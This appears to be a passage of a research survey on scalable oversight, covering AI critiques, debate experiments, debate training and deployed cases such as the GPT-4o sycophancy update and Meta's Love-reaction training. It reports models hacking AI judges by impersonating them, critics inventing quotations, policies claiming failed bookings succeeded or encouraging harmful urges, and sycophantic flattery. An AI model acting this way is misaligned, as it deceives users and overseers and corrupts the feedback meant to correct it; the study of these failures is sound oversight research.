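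Formal proof is much more thorough because a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The proof is written in a language such as Lean, and no expert has to search it for a hidden gap. In 2025, AI models were still much better at ordinary proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best formal model they compared solved less than 19 percent of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid ordinary proofs for almost 83 percent of a sample from that set. The difference was already shrinking, since a newer system, Seed-Prover, had formally solved 50 percent.

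An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the original question meant. If a definition is slightly wrong, the program may correctly verify a proof of a different claim. The program also doesn't check any plain-language explanation that comes with the proof, though that explanation is what a reward model would usually score. For much professional work, such as legal advice or a client report, nobody can write a complete formal specification. A program can confirm that the figures in the report add up, but an expert has to judge whether they answer the client's question.

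## AI help for raters: critiques and debates

When there are too few experts to read every suspect output, developers can have an AI model help ordinary raters. The model might list possible errors, answer the rater's questions, or argue with a second model while the rater decides which model is right. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and it aims to let people supervise AI work they cannot reliably check alone.

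Researchers often test these methods by "sandwiching". They choose a task at which a model is better than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then do the task with the model's help, and the researchers score the results against the experts' answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk with a model did better than the model alone or people without its help.

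Help doesn't always work this well. In the GPT-3.5 experiment described earlier, people who questioned the model were right less often than if they had accepted its first answer every time. A fair test therefore has to compare the assisted person's score with the model's score alone. Sandwiching also treats the experts' answers as correct, so it can't detect errors that the experts also miss.

### Real flaws and invented ones

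The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model describes what may be wrong with an output. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people summaries with model-written critiques. Recchia and colleagues report that this helped people find about 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model trained on subtle bugs that contractors had inserted into model-written programs.

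*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both projects as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but adds that critics can also invent problems. It also mentions a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models were better critics but produced outputs that were harder to critique.

Invented flaws can cancel part of the benefit of critiques. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, unaided raters reject 35 percent of the bad outputs and 20 percent of the good ones. If raters believe invented flaws as readily as real ones, and critiques therefore raise both rates by half, raters will reject 52.5 percent of the bad outputs but also 30 percent of the good ones.

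| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected | 140 of 400 | 210 of 400 |
| Good outputs rejected | 120 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 54% | 54% |

Raters catch 70 more bad outputs, but they also reject 60 more good ones, which enter the training data labeled as bad. A rejection is no more reliable than before. A study that counted only the flaws raters found would miss these wrong rejections and report a clear success.

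To count invented flaws, researchers need outputs whose real flaws they already know. *FindTheFlaws* provides such outputs for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong and often where. For the science questions, experts edited flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. A later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models, the best of which identified the first error in 69 percent of these science solutions.

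A critique can also give a bad reason for the right verdict. GPT-4 wrote explanations supporting the correct verdict on 648 programs, and annotators found problems in 323 of the explanations. These problems may not affect the labels on those programs, but a rater who accepts a bad reason may accept it again when it supports the wrong verdict.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. Two medical reviewers checked 2,383 sentences of model-written arguments about surgery. At least one objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. If an AI critic flagged one of the other 479, the reviewers would disagree about whether it was right.

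### When the AI's advice is wrong

Critiques are safest if raters can tell when a critique is wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, first rated 12 videos on a five-point scale for each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how much they agreed, and could change their own rating.

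The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They dropped the unclear cases, which left 26 planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

Experts caught the planted errors 44 percent of the time and objected to the AI's correct scores 10 percent of the time. They caught 51 percent of the scores that were too high and 40 percent of those that were too low. They caught bigger errors more often, but still missed 45 percent of those that were four points off, the largest possible gap.

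At these rates, many objections would be mistaken. If 10 of every 100 AI verdicts were wrong, experts would object to about 13 of the 100, and only about four of those 13 verdicts would be wrong.

The planted errors did limited damage because the experts seldom changed their ratings. They revised 21 percent of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. The experts rated each output before seeing the AI's score, which may have protected them from its errors but also limited how much they benefited when it was correct. In adjudication, developers could likewise collect the rater's score before showing the AI's, then recheck the outputs on which the two disagree.

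The experts' average error on the unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. This may overstate the gain, since one researcher set the reference ratings after reading those comments. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI help.

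In one example, an AI critic flagged an error that a majority vote of the experts would have missed. The narration in a biology video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, but replication happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

FindTheFlaws provides some evidence on whether it helps to warn raters that the outputs are suspect. Clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, 80 percent of which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but their own choices matched the official answers only 51 to 59 percent of the time.

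Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20 percent of such questions. After this warning, the clinician who reviewed the whole set agreed with the model less often, though still 58 percent of the time (down from 69), and agreed with the official answers more often (58 percent, up from 46). The other clinicians, who divided the set among themselves, showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that warnings help, because the questions after the warning may have been clearer.

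On the 222 questions whose official answer at least one clinician had confirmed, the best AI reviewer identified the specific error in 80 percent of the flawed answers, compared with 34 percent for a clinician. This suggests that an AI critic would have helped. However, the researchers had selected the questions to defeat GPT-4, which was not among the models they tested as reviewers. A critic may do worse on outputs found by searching for ones that fool similar models.

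### Debate and consultancy

A rater who reads a single critique has to decide alone whether it is fair. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two models argue for opposing answers while a judge decides between them. The method relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one model argue for one answer. In many versions the judge can ask questions, and the researchers assign the model the wrong answer about half the time.

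Consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for how raters ordinarily judge a persuasive output. The rater reads the best case for an answer, and nobody points out what was left out or made up. RLHF can make that case more convincing even when the answer is wrong, as Wen and colleagues found in their experiments.

An ordinary model normally defends an answer it reached itself, so forcing a model to defend wrong answers half the time may exaggerate how often ordinary raters are misled. That setup is probably closer to adjudicating adversarial outputs, because an adversarial search deliberately collects bad ones.

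In some early debate experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments. Human judges outperformed AI judges in every format. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see. Such quotes would still help a rater who has no time to read a long source.

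### One critique for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems where the judge could see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and all the judges were AI models. A stronger model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it and explained why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer explained its solution and there was no critic.

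The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, in percentage points. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
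| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions it approved) fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false negative rate barely changed. If human raters' false positive rate fell by 10 points in the example of 1,000 suspects, they would approve 220 bad outputs instead of 260, and 60 percent of their rejections would be right instead of 54 percent.

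The pairings that improved were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic had no such advantage, and the share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved any independent checking fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one.

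Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would be enough. Before adding a critic to adjudication, developers could measure how well the critic and the unaided raters each do on outputs with known labels, then see whether raters check the critic's claims.

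Most of the benefit came from one critique. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Using a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit came from independent criticism and not just from more text.

However, a judge who relies on a critic can repeat the critic's mistakes. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The critic erred mostly by approving wrong solutions. If an adversarial output fools both the reward model and the critic, the critic will endorse it, and the rater may become more confident in the wrong verdict.

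### How people judge debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each question, the judges chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

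About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false statement about how the US government regulated them in the 1970s. In the debates, one copy of the model defended each statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy made no real difference to accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but it made participants more confident. This is worrying for ordinary rating, because a persuasive one-sided response can make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

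After a debate, people still chose the false statement 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Part of the gain could therefore have come from people who abandoned a false belief and then guessed. The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 90 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence because it remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

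Carro and colleagues got their best results from weighted voting, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. Groups using it were right 65.3 percent of the time after debate, compared with 45.8 percent before. Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individuals were already right about 61 percent of the time after reading it, so weighted voting added only about four points and simple voting about one.

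Confidence was informative in this experiment. Among people who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate, 75 percent were right. Developers who kept only these verdicts would have labels for just over a quarter of the cases, and a quarter of those labels would be wrong. Confidence may be less useful for outputs trained to win approval, since Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained with RLHF.

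Letting people discuss the question after they had read the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before discussion and 62.2 percent after. In panels of AI judges built from a single model, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Adjudicators should therefore probably record their verdicts independently before discussing a case, and should not have to reach agreement.

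Debate raised accuracy for some individual AI judges and lowered it for others. Among judges with no assigned belief, accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72 to 48 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned many of the facts, which left little room for improvement.

The questions were short and factual, and the researchers wrote the statements without having domain experts verify them. Debaters would have many more places to hide an error in a long proof or a legal memo. The researchers also didn't train the debaters to win, so the experiment doesn't show how people would handle a debater that had learned what convinces them.

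### Errors the debater can exploit

A critic can point out something that a rater overlooked, but may not be able to change how the rater weighs it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* separates these two problems in a simulation based on Codenames, a word-guessing game. A language model gives a clue, and a program guesses the words most similar to it until it guesses a "bad" word. A good clue leads to many correct guesses first.

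A simulated overseer scores the clues. The negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words. The biased overseer looks at every word but underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue. In the critique version, a second model points out bad words that the program is likely to guess too early.

The researchers trained the clue-giver partly to fool the overseer. Without critiques, the negligent overseer scored 25 percent of clues accurately and the biased one 22 percent. With critiques, the negligent overseer's accuracy rose to 91 percent, the same as a flawless overseer's. The biased one's rose to 65 percent, no better than with consultancy.

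The code guarantees that critiques make up for negligence, so the simulation mainly illustrates the distinction, which is useful for adjudication. If a rater approves a response because they never checked a quotation, a critic can tell them that the quotation isn't in the source. But a rater who finds a confident tone persuasive may read a valid objection and still prefer the response.

Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that if judges make systematic errors, a dishonest debater can exploit them to win the debate. Voudouris and colleagues call for solutions and suggest that juries could help if the judges are diverse enough not to share the same bias.

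The experiments by Carro and colleagues offer some support for diverse juries. In three-judge panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (26 versus 18 percent). In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often (26 versus 19 percent). Discussion improved the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent, while panels with only one model became slightly less accurate.

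The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters defended assigned statements, while a dishonest debater would look for the claims that judges are worst at evaluating. The results therefore measure a jury's average performance, but adversarial outputs are closer to the worst case.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate also depends on the honest side being able to find the error. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. A critic might know that the conclusion is false but have time to check only ten steps, giving it a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake. If it misses the mistake, the judge has to weigh a detailed proof against a vague objection. Barnes and colleagues described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

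It is a realistic concern for outputs such as the flawed proofs in IMProofBench, which often had only one bad step.

The main theoretical reply is *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

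The estimator can cast doubt on the proof without locating the error. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole proof has only a 37 percent chance of being right. To defend the proof, the prover must show that particular estimates are too low.

The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that tiny changes in the estimates must not decide the result. The 100-step proof shows why this is needed. Raising each step's chance of being right from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the whole proof's chance from 37 to 90 percent, but few people could reliably tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent.

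Even when honesty is provably the best strategy, models may not learn it in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover-estimator games and found that the models often exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

Recchia and colleagues raise the related difficulty that some good answers are hard to justify in words. A model may correctly predict the next word of a document from thousands of small patterns, but a different word may be easier to defend, and training the model to win debates could then favor that word. The same could happen with judgments of style or tone, where an experienced editor may be right without being able to give a convincing reason.

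### Training a policy against a critic

A critic can help a judge label existing outputs. Developers can also use debate while training the policy, so that it produces fewer misleading outputs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate training reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

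In the debate version, the same policy learned both to write solutions and to critique them. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the solution writer scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25.

Without the critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

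With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two. The stability is more important than this small gain, because without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

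Without a critic, the policy learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it evaluated one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Adjudicators who work with preference pairs may face the same problem, although the experiment involved no human judges.

In early experiments with no length limit, the critic also hacked the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but a short limit could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it.

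Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating them, and they ended up behaving like critics with an adversarial prompt. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weak judge more reliable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title that a misleading critic can be acceptable in training if the solutions improve, because developers discard the critiques afterward and keep only the policy that writes the solutions. They compare such a critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

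Adjudication differs because the verdict becomes training data, so a false critique can produce a wrong label. When a critic objects to everything, the rater learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to check each complaint. A critic that can agree with a response, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, seems better suited to labeling than one rewarded for winning.

It's less clear whether the critic should be a different model from the policy. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, analyzes debate mathematically and concludes that it loses its special advantage when both models have identical training data. But Kenton and colleagues got better results with one model in both roles, perhaps because the judge was weaker than that model. A copy of the policy can point out a skipped step that the judge missed, but it may not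 recognize an error that comes from a false belief it shares with the policy. A critic with different training would be better for finding such errors.

A critic that can recognize an error may still have trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. Another critic, trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was too noisy.

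## Cases from deployed systems

Companies also use ordinary users' reactions to train and compare models. When this has gone wrong in a released product, some companies have publicly explained what people approved of and why nobody stopped it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fueled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them.

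OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, a frank reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but three points lower on user ratings. The frank reply leads by 0.2 points overall if the weights are 80 percent for the main signal and 20 percent for user ratings, but trails by 0.2 if they are 70 and 30 percent. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the user ratings, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

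Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But such tests count thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people tend to reward flattery, then flattery raises both the training reward and the test result.

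Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed a vague impression from a few experts against favorable numbers from users, went with the numbers, and later called that the wrong decision.

Users soon complained. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

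People could therefore recognize the flaw, even though the test users had seemed to approve of the model. One possible reason is that flattery looks harmless in a single reply but becomes obvious after a dozen. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. If this is right, adjudicators might catch more flaws of this kind by reading several outputs from the same policy together. However, the people who complained may not have been the same people who liked the model.

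The episode is consistent with the rating experiments in which people sometimes preferred a convincing falsehood to a correction, and with the theory that optimization can amplify a small preference for agreement.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight.

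Noticing a fault early still matters because the fault can spread to later models. In the goblin case, one personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop in training spread the fault to other modes. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the fault too.

### Users are not annotators

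Paid annotators usually follow written instructions and often rate answers to prompts that other people wrote. Users who click thumbs-up have no instructions and no duty to check facts. They may also like an answer because it praises their work or supports something they already believe. If Shapira and colleagues are right that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, user ratings should be especially prone to it.

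One reason to use these ratings anyway is that expert annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use a product, as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues. This argument is persuasive for matters of taste, where the user is arguably the best judge, but less so for facts.

A policy can also learn more about a user than about an annotator, because a user's messages can show what that person wants to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

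In one experiment, researchers trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give the model low ratings when it mentioned the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues' CUDA example predicts the same behavior, because in both cases the rater never sees the evidence of failure.

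In another task, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement, but the policy learned to recognize and encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An adjudicator who read a random sample of its conversations would probably have seen few problems.

Williams and colleagues also had an AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. On the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about success, but the policy learned to deceive users more subtly by talking them out of booking. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what a policy can learn from such feedback but does not measure how often real people give it.

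### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta later trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can add to a message. Users add them to about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers used this model alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the policy, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

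| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy learned to end conversations. In one case it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

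Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the Love reactions each model received in live tests. A policy can therefore learn something useless from a reward model that accurately predicts people's reactions.

This experiment had a control group, so the extra hearts and goodbyes came from the training. But it had no gold labels, and the helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so part of the score's drop could reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. Hearts were also a very sparse signal, since a 28 percent increase amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 responses.

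### Llama 4 and the style of winning answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote and ranks models by the votes. These rankings can influence which models developers release and promote.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, where it ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the public version, users noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and changed its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats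 on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labeled the entry experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI model compare its answers with the experimental version's. Their figures imply that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97 percent of pairs and more enthusiastic in at least 95 percent. They did not check which answers were correct, so the comparison does not show that voters approved more errors.

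The operators had already measured how much style affects votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ is a normalized difference in style, and $\gamma$ is its effect. For length, the difference is divided by the total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The effect of length was 0.249, so a one-unit lead would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50 to 56 percent. Lists, headers and bold text had effects of 0.031 or less once length was in the formula.

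Correcting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In 2025, the site, now called Arena, added emoji and tone to the correction. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and that the experimental Llama fell in the ranking after the correction.

As LMSYS acknowledges, the correction may remove some real quality, because explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The correction also adjusts the models' scores without identifying which votes were wrong, so it can improve a ranking but can't supply labels for individual outputs.

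Findeis and colleagues measured how closely preferences matched various traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. On Chatbot Arena, votes matched structured formatting (0.17) somewhat more closely than factual correctness (0.11), as judged by an AI model. In a separate dataset, hired experts favored wordy responses (0.30 to 0.32), though less strongly than non-experts did (0.37).

Companies can also test many private versions of a model and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) claims that this can add more than 100 points to a score, enough to win 64 percent of battles against an otherwise equal model. Arena disputes this. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 52 percent of battles, and expects the advantage to vanish as new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck, but not for a liking for emoji that most voters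 share.

### Do voters check the evidence?

Citations provide a more direct test of whether people check what they approve. *Search Arena* (2025) studied a site for comparing AI search answers and found that citations supporting a claim raised an answer's chance of winning (an effect of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Similarly, readers in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted invented statistics that they could have looked up in the passage.

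Voters were more careful on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) found that they preferred correctly attributed citations and that length had a smaller effect (0.141) than on Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The sites differ in both their voters and their questions, so it isn't clear whether the voters' expertise explains the difference.

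Two groups rechecked votes from Chatbot Arena. In the check reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Berkeley graduate students spent three to five minutes on each battle, using a search engine to check facts. They agreed with the voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

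Those mistakes did not change which model won overall. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81 percent of battles according to voters, and in 87 and 89 percent according to the two experts. Random errors produce this pattern. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about close contests or answers tuned to win votes.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent. If its reviewers were choosing between the same two answers, that is about the rate random choice would produce, and it is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley result. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes or treated ties, and because it sells annotation, it has a commercial interest in making unpaid votes look bad. But in one convincing example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and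 117 square inches.

### A standard that moves

Voters' standard for an acceptable answer can change even if they are consistent in which answer they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't fully explain the rise.

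This matters for adjudication because adjudicators judge whether each output is bad on its own, not compared with another output. If they become stricter between rounds of hardening, they will reject more outputs even if the outputs are no worse, and some acceptable responses will enter the training data as bad examples. Developers could detect the change by including the same reference outputs in each round. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift similarly, by using votes on other unchanged models to correct each model's results. They studied volunteers, though, and paid adjudicators with written guidelines might be more consistent.

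### Which failures come to light

Anyone who read enough responses could see the flattery, emoji, goodbyes and goblins. But a user who believes an invented statistic may click thumbs-up and never complain, so the company has no reason to investigate. Companies also choose which of their failures to describe in public.

The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people approve bad outputs or which kinds of errors they miss most. A company could estimate both by having experts fact-check a random sample of highly rated responses, including those that nobody had complained about.
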